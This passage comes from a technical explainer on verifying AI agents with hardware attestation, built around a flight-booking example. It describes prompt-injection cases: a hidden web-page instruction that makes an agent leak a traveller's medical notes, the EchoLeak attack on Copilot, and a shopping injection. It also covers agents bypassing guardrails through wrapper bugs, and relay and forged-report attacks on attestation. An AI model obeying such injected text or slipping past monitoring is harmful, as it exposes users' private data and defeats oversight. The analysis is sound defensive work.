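| Agent's response in the same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

The paper gives the average slowdown as 34%, which matches the mean of the two Llama Guard rows, but the mean of all four rows is 30%. Most of the delay comes from encryption and relaying network traffic in and out of the enclave. Creating a report took another 97.8 ms and verifying one took 5.1 ms, which is little compared with a two-second wait for an answer.

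The cost of the machine rose far more. The enclave has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory, including a Linux kernel, so it needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour, while the same agent without a TEE can run on one that costs $0.0104 an hour. This raises the monthly cost 18.5-fold, from $7.50 to about $138. For a single agent, the increase would matter little to an AI company but might matter to a hobbyist.

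Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe texts, so a response with a valid report can still be harmful. Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest developer find wording that gets past it. The private agent runs inside the same enclave, so if a bug in the wrapper lets the agent execute commands there, the agent can bypass the guardrail without changing *m*. The paper suggests accepting only instructions, not executable code, from the developer.

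Two details of the experiment weaken the proof further. The tests called Llama Guard through an outside API, so the report shows that the wrapper requested a verdict but not which model returned it. In the chat version, the report covers the response but not the question, so a user who receives a signed "No" cannot tell from the report what the agent was refusing.

### Attesting several agents on one machine

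*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that measures more of the agent and runs many agents on one machine. It is built for AMD servers with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be wasteful, since each machine takes about 18 seconds to start and an AMD server can run only about 500 of them. Omega instead puts the agents in a single confidential virtual machine and separates them with AMD's privilege levels, which let more privileged software block less privileged software from parts of memory. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages the agents and enforces their policies runs at the next, and the agents and the model run at the lowest.

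Omega attests the parts of this system separately and reuses what it has already measured:

- **The platform, once per user.** The user sends a nonce. The AMD chip signs a report that covers the nonce, a hash of the GPU's own report and a hash of a new public key. After checking the report, the user sets up an encrypted channel with that key.
- **The application, on its first run.** Omega hashes the agent's code, the model, the policy from the agent's provider and any added data, such as small sets of extra weights that adapt the model to a task. It keeps these hashes in protected memory.
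- **Each request.** Omega hashes the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It combines them with the stored hashes and a new nonce in one report.

If the AI company changes the travel agent's policy, the next report has a new policy hash and the same model hash. Two agents can share a model but have different policies, so a verifier can accept one and reject the other.

Omega took 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. It can store the results, so it mostly doesn't need to repeat these steps. Attesting the input and output of each request added about 200 ms. Excluding measurement, each turn of an agent's work took on average 7% longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, which are lighter but give no protection from the cloud company. Omega was 5–20% faster than a setup that gives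 each agent its own confidential virtual machine, and needed about a tenth of the memory.

The policies are short logical rules that Omega checks outside the agent before each tool call. For the flight, a rule could allow the booking tool only if the price is at most $600 and the agent has not already made a booking. Because the report includes a hash of the policy, the airline can check that this rule was in force.

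These figures come from a prototype without the privilege levels or the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues timed the switches between levels separately and estimate that they would add at most 0.03%. The estimate is plausible, but nobody has yet tested the separation needed to run strangers' agents safely on one machine. The attestation protocol has better support. Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for checking security protocols, to prove that a valid report means a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware reports are accurate, and the design assumes that software keeps behaving as it did when Omega measured it.

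### When the software changes after the check

Software can change after it is measured. An attacker may exploit a bug in the running program or insert a module into the kernel, and an agent may download new code during normal work. The airline relies on the software after checking it, but the report covers only what the hardware had measured by the time of the check. The MITRE framework narrows this gap by collecting three layers of evidence.

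| Layer | Question | Typical evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with acceptable firmware? | Signed reports from the processor and every GPU | At start-up and in later checks |
| Image | Did the machine load the intended software? | Hashes of programs, instructions and model files | At start-up and whenever a component starts |
| Runtime state | Is the software still intact and behaving normally? | Kernel tables, loaded modules, new processes, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

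A failure in any layer ends trust in the agent. The runtime layer can also return an alert, which lets operators learn how an agent normally behaves before they start blocking it.

Runtime evidence can take up gigabytes and reveals a lot about the machine. Spina and colleagues therefore place the component that evaluates it inside or next to the TEE and send out only a signed result. The airline then has to trust that component too, so they recommend including a hash of its settings in the image layer.

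The runtime layer can miss some attacks. An attacker can redirect kernel functions through the kernel's own debugging features without altering the tables that the basic checks cover. Changing a single value in memory, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator, produces no signal. Agents written in Python are a particular problem because file hashes may miss scripts that the agent fetches or generates while it runs. The framework is also only a specification so far, with an open-source implementation listed as future work.

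Repeated attestation limits how long a change can go unnoticed. If checks run every *T* seconds and each takes *d* seconds to produce a verdict, a change that the evidence covers stays hidden for at most *T* + *d* seconds, and for *T*/2 + *d* seconds on average if it happens at a random time. The framework runs checks every 60 seconds by default. It recommends treating a machine as failed after two intervals of silence and limiting its credentials to a lifetime of two to three intervals.

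Suppose the travel agent passes a check at 12:00:00 and receives a credential valid for three minutes. An attacker alters it immediately afterwards. Ignoring the short time *d*, the airline stops trusting it as follows:

| What happens next | Trust ends at |
|---|---|
| The next check finds the change, and the airline follows the verdicts | 12:01:00 |
| The attacker stops the machine from sending evidence | 12:02:00 |
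| The airline looks only at the credential's expiry time | 12:03:00 |

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports how the interval between checks affects detection time in AEGIS, a system that monitors agents on scientific computing clusters. AEGIS records an agent's file access, network connections and tool use, and signs a summary at fixed intervals. It detected attacks after 50 ms with a 100 ms interval, 500 ms with a one-second interval, and five seconds with a ten-second interval. The delay was always half the interval because the researchers launched each attack midway between two checks. Shortening the interval from one second to 100 ms raised the verifier's processor use from 0.039% to 0.439%. AEGIS requires a site to control its own cluster and does not use TEE reports, so these results measure the effect of the interval but not the overhead of a hardware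 check.

Even a one-second interval is too long to protect a small secret. In the AEGIS tests, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes by the time the alarm came, which is enough for a diagnosis and a passport number. The airline should request a new check immediately before it releases the medical notes. The framework supports such checks on demand and recommends that the service holding the decryption keys release them only after the check passes. The new check must include runtime evidence, because an AMD chip would only repeat its launch measurement. The check cannot protect notes that the agent has already read, so an attacker who gets in a second later can still copy them.

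An attacker might also alter the agent and restore it between two checks. Evidence about the current state, such as a hash of a kernel table, would then look normal. An append-only record of every program the machine has loaded would still contain the attacker's program, so a careful verifier asks for both kinds of evidence.

Signed records of an agent's actions help with what the checks miss. Omega logs each tool call, policy decision and result, and returns the relevant entries with the answer. It encrypts the log and numbers the entries, so the machine's operator cannot alter an entry or restore an old copy of the log unnoticed. The MITRE framework also puts the verdicts in a public append-only log, which would expose a company that suppressed a failure or showed the airline an old pass. In a dispute over a $700 ticket, such records can establish that the agent sent the booking and which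 policy allowed it, but not why the model chose that flight.

### Why prompt injection leaves the report valid

Suppose the travel agent looks for a hotel near the interview and opens a page with a hidden instruction for any agent reading it to copy the traveller's medical notes into the "special requests" field of the booking form. The page enters the model's input along with the developer's instructions and the traveller's request, and the model can't reliably distinguish which of them it should follow. The model includes the notes in the booking it produces, and the program submits the form.

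The weights, instructions and program have the same hashes as before, and the processor has run exactly the approved code, so if the hotel sends a new nonce, it gets another valid report. Signing the input and output does not help either, because the signature would correctly show that this input led to this output.

Attestation tells a verifier less about an agent than about ordinary software, whose code fixes what it can do with its data. An agent's next step depends on the meaning of the text it reads. Forough and colleagues conclude that hardware isolation cannot prevent prompt injection, which the MITRE framework leaves out of scope. In 2025 researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack in which a single malicious email made Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. The attack did not require any change to the Copilot software, so an attestation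 report on that software would have stayed valid.

Rules enforced outside the model can limit the damage from an attack. Bodea and colleagues consider an attack in which a shopping agent is told that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A policy that permits only one purchase stops it. Attestation is useful here because the verifier can confirm that the rule was in force, whatever the model did. AEGIS similarly sets limits on files, addresses and data volumes. In tests by Li and colleagues, it detected all four kinds of attack and raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions. When they turned off the component that recognises known injection text, one of the four attacks got through.

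An injected instruction that stays within the rules will usually succeed. The agent is allowed to contact the hotel and fill in its form, so a policy that checks only the address and the price would not stop it from sending the medical notes. The AI company could forbid the agent to put medical data in hotel bookings, but it would have to anticipate this problem, and some travellers need to tell a hotel about a condition.

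### What a chain of agents can prove

The airline may never deal with the traveller's agent directly. That agent might ask a comparison agent at another company to find a flight, and the comparison agent might pass the choice to a booking agent, which contacts the airline. Each agent may run on different hardware. Remote attestation normally involves one machine and one verifier, and according to Forough and colleagues, no current TEE can combine the results along such a chain. The MITRE framework lists attestation between agents as future work.

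What the airline can conclude depends on which reports it has and on what the agents' code does with the reports of others.

| What the airline verifies | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| The booking agent's report only | Approved software sent the booking. Anyone could have made or altered the request before that. |
| Reports from the traveller's agent and the booking agent, but none from the comparison agent | Approved software runs at both ends. The comparison agent could have changed or invented what it passed on. |
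| The booking agent's report, where the approved code accepts messages only from attested agents | The booking agent checked the comparison agent, by whatever rules its code contains. |
| Recent reports from all three, with every message signed by a key that the sender's report covers | Approved software handled the request at each step. |

In the third case, the airline relies on a check it did not make. This is reasonable if the airline has examined the booking agent's code and knows which reference values the code accepts. The airline learns about the traveller's agent only if the comparison agent's code applies a similar rule. Otherwise, the comparison agent may have taken instructions from an impostor, even if the booking agent verified the comparison agent correctly.

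The evidence also ages as it moves from agent to agent. If the traveller's agent passed its check ten minutes before the booking agent did, the airline's knowledge of the whole chain is at least ten minutes old, even if the booking agent's report is new.

A signature can protect some information that passes through an unattested agent. The traveller's agent can sign the dates and the price limit with a key that its report covers, and the comparison agent can forward the signed text. The airline can then detect any change to it. The signature does not cover anything the comparison agent adds, such as the statement that a $590 ticket was the cheapest available.

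Even a complete set of reports does not show that the agents kept to the traveller's wishes. The traveller's agent might ask for a flight "around $600", the comparison agent might treat $700 as close enough, and the booking agent might buy the ticket as instructed, all while running approved software. Forough and colleagues found no standard mechanism for proving that a final action stayed within what the user originally authorised. To refuse the $700 booking, the airline would need to see a limit that the traveller had approved, in a form no agent could alter.

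## Ruling out relayed and forged reports

The checks so far assume that a report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection and that only a genuine chip can sign one. A dishonest AI company can violate the first assumption by relaying a genuine report from another machine, and the second by using a stolen signing key to forge any report it likes.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

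Suppose the AI company has two machines. Machine A runs version 12 of the travel agent in a TEE. Machine B is an ordinary server running an altered version that keeps a copy of everything it receives. B contacts the airline and requests the traveller's stored profile, including the medical notes.

1. The airline sends B a nonce.
2. B forwards the nonce to A and asks for a report.
3. A's chip signs a report that contains the nonce and the approved measurement.
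4. B passes the report to the airline, which verifies it and sends B the notes.

This **relay attack** passes the verifier's checks because the certificates, firmware version, debug setting and measurement all belong to a real, approved machine. The nonce shows that a chip signed the report in the last few seconds, but not that the chip is in the machine asking for the notes.

The usual defence binds the connection's key into the report. The approved program on A generates a key pair (*sk*, *pk*) inside the TEE and gives the chip the value

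*d* = H(nonce ‖ *pk*),

which the chip includes in the signed report. The airline recomputes *d* and requires the other end of the connection to prove that it holds *sk*. B can copy the report and the public key, but *sk* has never left A's TEE, so B cannot complete the connection itself. If B only forwards messages between the airline and A, it sees encrypted data. The defence relies on the approved code to keep *sk* secret and to refuse to put other machines' keys in its reports, so whoever reviews the code should check both.

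Most designs build this into TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, and the combination is called **attested TLS**. A TLS connection starts with a handshake in which the client picks a secret number *x* and sends *gˣ*, and the server picks a secret *y* and sends *gʸ*. Both can then compute *gˣʸ*, which an eavesdropper cannot. From this shared secret they derive one set of keys for the rest of the handshake and another for the data that follows. The server also signs the messages exchanged so far with the private key that matches its certificate. Designers have to decide whether to send the report before, during or after the handshake, and what to put in it.

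### What formal analysis found

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined two of these designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft submitted to the IETF. They described each protocol and the attacker's powers in a formal language and used software to search for attacks. In both designs the report replaces the server's usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker on the network can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. If one such machine is compromised, the attacker can use it against every client of that software.

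In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that diversion is harmless as long as the machine that receives the connection is intact, because the same trustworthy software handles the data. This is true of software that gives its operator no special access to the data, but an agent follows its operator's instructions. If the travel agent were open source, a thief could run an unaltered copy in a genuine TEE, divert the airline's connection to it and ask the agent to display the passenger profile. The airline therefore needs the ordinary certificate as well as the report. Mihalcea makes this a goal for the IETF's future standard, along with binding the report to an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigned to the machine.

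Restoring the certificate does not stop relays. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) tested five repairs to the IETF draft. All five authenticated the server properly, but four did not tie the report to any of the connection's secrets. The fifth tied it to the handshake secrets but not to the key that encrypts the data afterwards.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, then tried seven choices of what to put in a report sent during the handshake, including the client's nonce, the server's public key, a value derived from the client's first message, and combinations of them. The software found a relay attack on every one. If the report contains only the nonce, the attack is the one machine B carried out. If it contains the public key, the attacker also needs the private key, and could get it if the operator supplies the key from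 outside the TEE at start-up or if a bug leaks it.

That condition makes the attack much harder. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10 but rates the attack as highly complex, and states that no complete workaround exists. Sakurai thinks the private key is unlikely to leak without a physical attack on the machine. But a key can also be guessable from the start. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poorly random numbers while signalling success. A program that made its key from such numbers would still get a valid report. They do not claim that anyone has broken an attested connection this way.

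Developers have taken the findings seriously. The IETF draft was withdrawn in July 2026, a day after the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its own implementation. In September the company Privasys moved to sending reports after the handshake. By then Sardar and colleagues had listed 14 published advisories, several about the same flaw, and they considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service still vulnerable. They also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because the flaw's score of 7.5 is higher than the scores of other known attacks on TEEs. The comparison is unfair because two of the worst physical attacks, which chip makers regard as outside what a TEE promises to resist, have no score.

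They recommend requesting the report after the handshake and including in it a value derived from the connection's final keys. Machine B would have one set of keys with the airline and another with A, so A's report would contain the wrong value. The airline can also request another report later over the same connection. Mihalcea wants agents to provide this kind of fresh evidence before actions such as payments. Sardar's formal analysis of the method was still in progress in November 2025, and the July 2026 summary of results lists no attack on it.

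*TLSLatch*, a system described in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), attests that the server's half of the key exchange, *gʸ*, came from inside the TEE. It relies on the certificate to show whose server it is. An operator can add TLSLatch without changing the application, its certificates or its TLS library.

Most of this work assumes that a client is checking a server. In the flight example, the server (the airline's website) is checking the client (the agent), and Sardar and colleagues make no claims about that arrangement. Until someone analyses it, the airline can rely less on the handshake by encrypting the medical notes with a public key that the agent's report covers. Machine B could then receive the notes but not read them, as long as the private key stays in the TEE.

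### When the service sees only a credential

Many companies would rather not have every service verify hardware reports. They can use a workload identity system, which checks a program once and gives it a credential that other services accept. **SPIFFE** is an open standard for naming programs and giving them such credentials, and **SPIRE** is software that implements it. Sakurai describes a SPIRE plug-in by Pontes and colleagues that adds attestation of AMD confidential virtual machines. With it, the travel agent would obtain and use a credential as follows:

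1. The agent's machine sends its report to a SPIRE server run by the AI company.
2. The server verifies the report and compares the measurement with the company's list of approved software.
3. The server issues a short-lived credential, called an SVID, that gives the agent a name such as "travel-agent/booking".
4. The agent presents the credential to the airline, which checks the signature, the name and the expiry time.

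The airline needs no code for AMD or Intel reports and no reference values. But all it has verified is that the AI company's server gave this name to the holder of the credential. It has to take the following on trust:

- The server really checked a report, and did so correctly.
- The list of approved software contains nothing the airline would object to.
- The software has not changed since the check.
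- The private key behind the credential is inside the TEE that the server checked.
- Nobody has broken into the server, which could issue any name to any program.

A short lifetime helps only with the third of these, by limiting how long the airline relies on an old check. The credential's form also matters, because an SVID can be either a certificate, whose holder must prove possession of a private key, or a signed token, which anyone with a copy can use until it expires.

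This arrangement makes sense within one company, because the company that runs the SPIRE server also bears the loss from any mistake. It works badly for the airline, because the AI company is the party under suspicion and is checking itself. The airline could ask for the hardware report along with the credential, or accept credentials only from a server that an independent organisation runs. The credential alone is probably enough for showing fares or taking a small payment.

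### Forged reports

Binding a key into the report does not help if an attacker can forge the report. Researchers showed several times in 2025 and 2026 that attackers can do this, and for far less money than most people had assumed.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Hardware affected | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Physical, for under 45 minutes | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Out of scope; no fix |
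| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Low-cost | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Out of scope; no fix |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical, for about 15 minutes | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Out of scope; no fix |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Full control of the server's software and firmware | None beyond the server | AMD's third-generation EPYC chips, code-named Milan | AMD fixed the way in in 2021 and plans nothing more |

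SGX is an older Intel technology that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Intel's TDX reports still depend on SGX because SGX programs hold the keys that sign them. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory.

The three attacks from 2025 all require attaching equipment to the server's memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. They extracted an Intel signing key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign reports for software that was not in a TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest rating.

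They also presented an NVIDIA GPU's report from a different computer as their own. This is a relay within a single machine, since the CPU and GPU sign separate reports and the verifier has to know that both come from the same machine. Omega, the system for running many agents on one machine, links the two reports with a hash, but an attacker who can forge the CPU's report can also forge the link.

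The physical attacks expose different keys on AMD machines. AMD, unlike Intel, does not keep the report-signing key in main memory, and Chuang and colleagues extracted keys that belonged to a program inside a confidential virtual machine. An attacker cannot forge AMD reports with those keys, but a relay attacker can use a program's private key to defeat a report that contains the matching public key. The airline could therefore lose the notes even if every AMD signature is genuine.

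Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*, summarising a report in Ars Technica, attributes WireTap and Battering RAM to the same weakness in how server chips encrypt memory. Intel has said that no software update can change the encryption, so the machines will stay vulnerable for as long as people use them. The verifier's routine checks do not help much, because the signature is valid, the firmware is current, and a revocation list can include a stolen key only after somebody discovers the theft.

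The 2026 attack is worse for AMD because a TEE is supposed to protect against an operator who controls all the software on the server but does not touch the hardware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which a Milan chip derives its signing keys. Anyone with that secret can calculate the key for every firmware version, so the verifier cannot stop this attack by requiring a minimum version.

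AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first half of the attack "a legacy attack" that firmware updates have prevented since 2021. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second half, extracting the secret, required no action because it depends on the first. This reply is unconvincing because an attacker can undo the update. The part of the chip that loads the firmware is fixed at manufacture and will accept an old version, so an operator can reinstall one, extract the secret and then sign reports as if the newest firmware were running. The airline's simplest protection is to refuse reports from Milan chips. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on that generation, and their proposed fixes include changes that AMD can make only in new hardware.

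### Proving who controls the machine

If chips cannot withstand an attacker with physical access to the server, the airline needs to know where the server is. An ordinary report does not include its location. For example, Google publishes the firmware of its confidential virtual machines, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can run it at home and obtain a report that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. Four methods add evidence about who controls the machine.

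**AMD's provider-specific key**, the VLEK, signs reports in place of the chip's own key. AMD derives it from a secret that it keeps for each registered cloud company, and the key's certificate names that company. A report signed with it should therefore come from a machine in that company's fleet. The certificate arrives with the signature, so the verifier doesn't need to match the report against a second document. But AMD appears to offer the key only to cloud companies. Servers receive it over a channel protected by the chip's own key, and Shen and Qin conclude that it is no more secure than that key, which is a serious limitation on Milan chips.

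**Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement** (POE) is signed by the machine's owner instead of the chip maker. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a particular machine, identified by a number in Intel's certificate, belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the number in the endorsement with the one in the certificate that accompanies the report. Any hosting company can issue endorsements, which would give a small European host the same standing as Google. If the owner resets the machine's SGX identity, the machine gets a new number, and reports forged with a key stolen earlier no longer match a current endorsement. Intel now includes the POE software in its attestation tools.

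**TEE Anchor** applies the same idea to chips from several makers. An organisation reads the chip identifier from each of its machines, checks it against the chip maker's certificates and signs a certificate that contains it. A verifier first checks the report itself, then checks that the chip's identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate. If an attacker extracts the key from a server at home and forges a report with it, the second check fails, because Intel's or AMD's certificate ties the key to that server's chip and no reputable organisation has signed a certificate for that chip. The verifier should take the identifier from the chip maker's certificate wherever possible, since someone who can forge a report can put any identifier in its body.

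*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes **Data Center Execution Assurance** (DCEA), which uses a TPM as a second source of evidence. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and both the TPM and the TEE measure how the virtual machine started. The verifier compares the two sets of measurements and checks the links between them, so an attacker cannot combine a TEE report from one machine with a TPM report from another. A stricter form of DCEA, for customers who rent a whole physical server, also checks the hypervisor, which none of the other three methods does. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud's Intel servers. DCEA does not yet work on AMD's chips because they lack registers that software can extend after launch.

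| Method | Who vouches for the machine | What the airline must trust | Chips covered | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider key | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD and the cloud company | AMD SEV-SNP | No second document to check |
| Intel POE | The machine's owner | Intel and the owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Probably close to TEE Anchor's, since the steps are similar |
| DCEA | The cloud company, through a certified TPM | The chip maker, the data centre and the TPM | Intel TDX; Arm's equivalent in principle | About 300 ms with a virtual TPM, 550 ms with a physical one |
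| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The chip maker and the organisation | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | About 5 ms |

Sakurai measured 5.2 ms of extra verification time for TEE Anchor on Intel TDX, an increase of 36% over the ordinary check. On SGX, with Microsoft's hosted verifier, the increase was 5.5 ms, or only 4.5%, because sending the report to Microsoft already took most of the time. The Arm results come from an emulator because no production hardware was available. The figures for DCEA measure how long a TPM takes to produce its signed statement, while those for TEE Anchor measure only the comparison of certificates, so they cover different work. The difference in delay is still real, because TEE Anchor does not need the TPM's statement. Neither delay would matter for a single flight booking, but half a second would add up for an agent that must prove itself to dozens of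 services or repeat the check every few seconds.

The TPM also brings its own vulnerabilities, some of which attackers have exploited without physical access. Rezabek and colleagues reply that if someone breaks the link to the TPM, the airline still has the ordinary guarantees of the TEE and is no worse off than before. This is correct as long as the airline doesn't treat DCEA as a reason to send data it would otherwise withhold.

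None of these methods checks which building a server is in. An endorsement shows that an organisation once registered a chip and has not withdrawn its signature, so a stolen or sold server still passes until the organisation revokes its certificate. TEE Anchor lets an organisation revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker, and checking the list of revoked certificates took less than a millisecond. An endorsement also gives no protection if an attacker extracted the chip's secret before the organisation bought the server. All of the methods except AMD's provider key depend on an identifier for a particular chip or TPM, which makes a machine easier to recognise from one visit to the next.

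The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper of that name, keeps a registry of chips and their locations for machines whose owners cannot or will not sign endorsements. Members currently send people to inspect the hardware, and a majority must approve each entry. This reduces reliance on one company's signature, but the process is too slow to cover a large cloud.

In the flight example, someone other than the AI company should endorse the servers. If the company owns the servers and endorses them itself, the airline learns only that the company it wanted to check has physical access to them. An endorsement from a cloud company that rents the servers out is much more useful. A few AI developers, such as Google, run their agents on their own cloud, so for those agents the airline would need an endorsement from an outside data centre or an independent inspector.

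### Trusting the operator after all

Developers adopted TEEs to avoid trusting the company that runs the server, but proof of ownership requires them to trust it again. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recommended such endorsements, a reader asked whether the advice amounted to admitting that TEEs do not work and that everyone should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

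The author answered that the failure is narrower. The attacks work when the attacker has physical access to the machine, and an endorsement from a guarded data centre addresses that case. The TEE still protects against software attacks from the host, at least where no flaw like the one in Milan applies. Rezabek and colleagues add an economic argument: a cloud company that tampered with its customers' servers would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for the airline, because the cloud company has little use for one traveller's diagnosis, whereas the AI company may want the data to train models or sell advertisements.

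Companies that had relied on hardware reports alone have mostly accepted the conclusion. The WireTap paper recommends that networks stop admitting unknown operators based on an attestation report. According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them.

The argument from reputation fails when a government gives the order. A cloud company may have to comply and may be forbidden to tell anyone, so its reputation does not suffer. The essay cites national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters are a weak example, because ordering a company to tamper with a running machine would require some other legal power. But the general concern is sound. The essay also speculates that a government could obtain signing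 keys from Intel or AMD. Sakurai's description of attestation lends this some support, because the chip maker certifies a signing key based on knowing either the key or the secret behind it. With the chip maker's keys and the cloud company's cooperation, a government could bypass the TEE entirely.

Using several operators in different countries helps detect manipulated results, but it doesn't keep data private. If several clouds each calculate the price of the same ticket, a manipulated price stays hidden only if all of them cheat in the same way. With medical notes, every operator that holds them is another place where someone can steal them or a court can demand them.

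Dionna Glaze, who worked on the transparency of Google's firmware until 2025, offers a realistic defence of the technology. Glaze describes its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", and rejects the goal of removing the host from the circle of trust because no security layer has ever been unbreakable. Without a TEE, an administrator can copy a virtual machine's memory with an ordinary command and leave little trace. A TEE forces an attacker to get equipment past the guards and attach it to a particular server, or to subvert the firmware, and more people are likely to find out. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, similarly concludes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but can make attacks from the host more complex if used correctly.

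How much that protects a traveller depends on who wants the data. It should keep a curious administrator, or an AI company that rents its servers, from reading the notes of a traveller with a medical condition. It protects much less against a government with authority over the cloud company, and a traveller facing that threat would be safer if the airline never sent the notes to the agent.

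## Working out what an identity check reveals and to whom

To rule out forged reports, an airline may ask which chip signed a report and which company controls the machine. It may also ask for proof that the traveller authorised the booking. This information makes the agent harder to fake, but it can also help others track the traveller. Flanagan warns that the information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could identify its user, even though identifying a program as an agent need not. Ordinary web tracking shows that somebody visited several airlines' websites. An agent's messages can also show what that person wanted and what constraints they had, which in the flight example include a medical condition and a secret job interview.

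### Who learns what from one booking

Suppose the builders of the booking system give no special thought to privacy. The AI company rents a server from a cloud provider. A credential issuer gives the agent a delegation credential, a signed statement of what the traveller has authorised it to do. The airline forwards the agent's attestation report to an outside verifier. The agent books the flight and then a hotel, which makes the same checks.

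| Party | What it learns from the booking itself | What the checks add |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | The route, the dates and, at purchase, the passenger's name | The AI company, the software version, the chip identifier and everything in the delegation credential |
| Verifier | Nothing | The software version, the chip identifier, the time, and that the airline is asking |
| Credential issuer | Nothing | The traveller's name and what the agent may do; also every service the agent visits, if services contact the issuer at each use |
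| Chip maker | Nothing | Which chip someone is checking and when, if the verifier fetches the chip's certificate |
| AI company | Everything the traveller tells the agent, including the condition and the interview | Which services demand checks |
| Anyone who later combines the logs | Whatever each log contains | Shared identifiers that join the flight, the hotel and other uses of the agent into one history |

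The AI company learns the most about the traveller, whichever check the airline uses. A better check can withhold the budget and the purpose of the trip from the airline and prevent the airline's records from matching the hotel's. The airline will still eventually learn who the traveller is, because the ticket needs a name. Withholding the budget could save the traveller money, because an airline that sees a limit of $600 has little reason to offer a seat for $450.

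The traveller's employer takes no part in the booking, but it could buy data from someone who does. It may also run the network the traveller uses at work. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that the pattern of encrypted traffic between a user and an agent can reveal which agent it is and the user's occupation. An employer could therefore recognise a travel-booking agent on the office network without decrypting anything.

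### Chip identifiers

All the major server TEEs expose the chip identifier that ownership endorsements rely on. According to Sakurai, Intel puts it in the certificate that normally accompanies a report, while AMD and Arm put it in the report itself. The identifier stays the same when the signing keys change, so anyone who sees the reports can recognise the machine as long as the chip is in service.

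How much the chip identifier reveals about the traveller depends on how many people share the machine. If each of the 500 or so confidential virtual machines on an AMD server handles a single user's agent, the identifier narrows the AI company's million users to 500 at any moment. If each virtual machine serves thousands of people, the identifier reveals little about any of them. On the traveller's own computer, it would work as a permanent serial number for them.

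Intel restricts which programs may read the identifier, partly to prevent abuse in privacy-sensitive settings. But its documentation also lists the ability to "Prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted" among the reasons for data centres to run their own attestation service. A company checking its own servers wants to identify each one, while a person with a laptop does not want websites to recognise the machine. An agent that runs in a data centre on behalf of one person fits neither case well.

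On AMD machines, what a report reveals also depends on the cloud provider. According to the confidential-computing company enclaive, Azure and Google Cloud sign reports with the chip's own key, while AWS uses AMD's provider-specific key. An AWS certificate therefore identifies Amazon rather than a particular processor. But the report also has a field for the chip identifier, so a builder has to check that too.

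The certificate lookup can also leak information. According to an IETF wiki page, requests to AMD's certificate service include the chip's hardware identifier. A verifier that looks up the certificate for every check therefore reveals to AMD which chip it is checking and when. The AI company can prevent this by fetching the certificate once and sending it with each report.

### Software versions, keys and credentials

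Everyone who uses version 12 of the travel agent has the same measurement, so it reveals little about any one of them. But if the AI company customises the agent by adding a tool for passengers who need medical help, and includes that tool in the measurement, the new hash distinguishes the people who use it from other users. Separate hashes for the model, instructions and tools give the airline more information about the software, but they also divide users into smaller groups.

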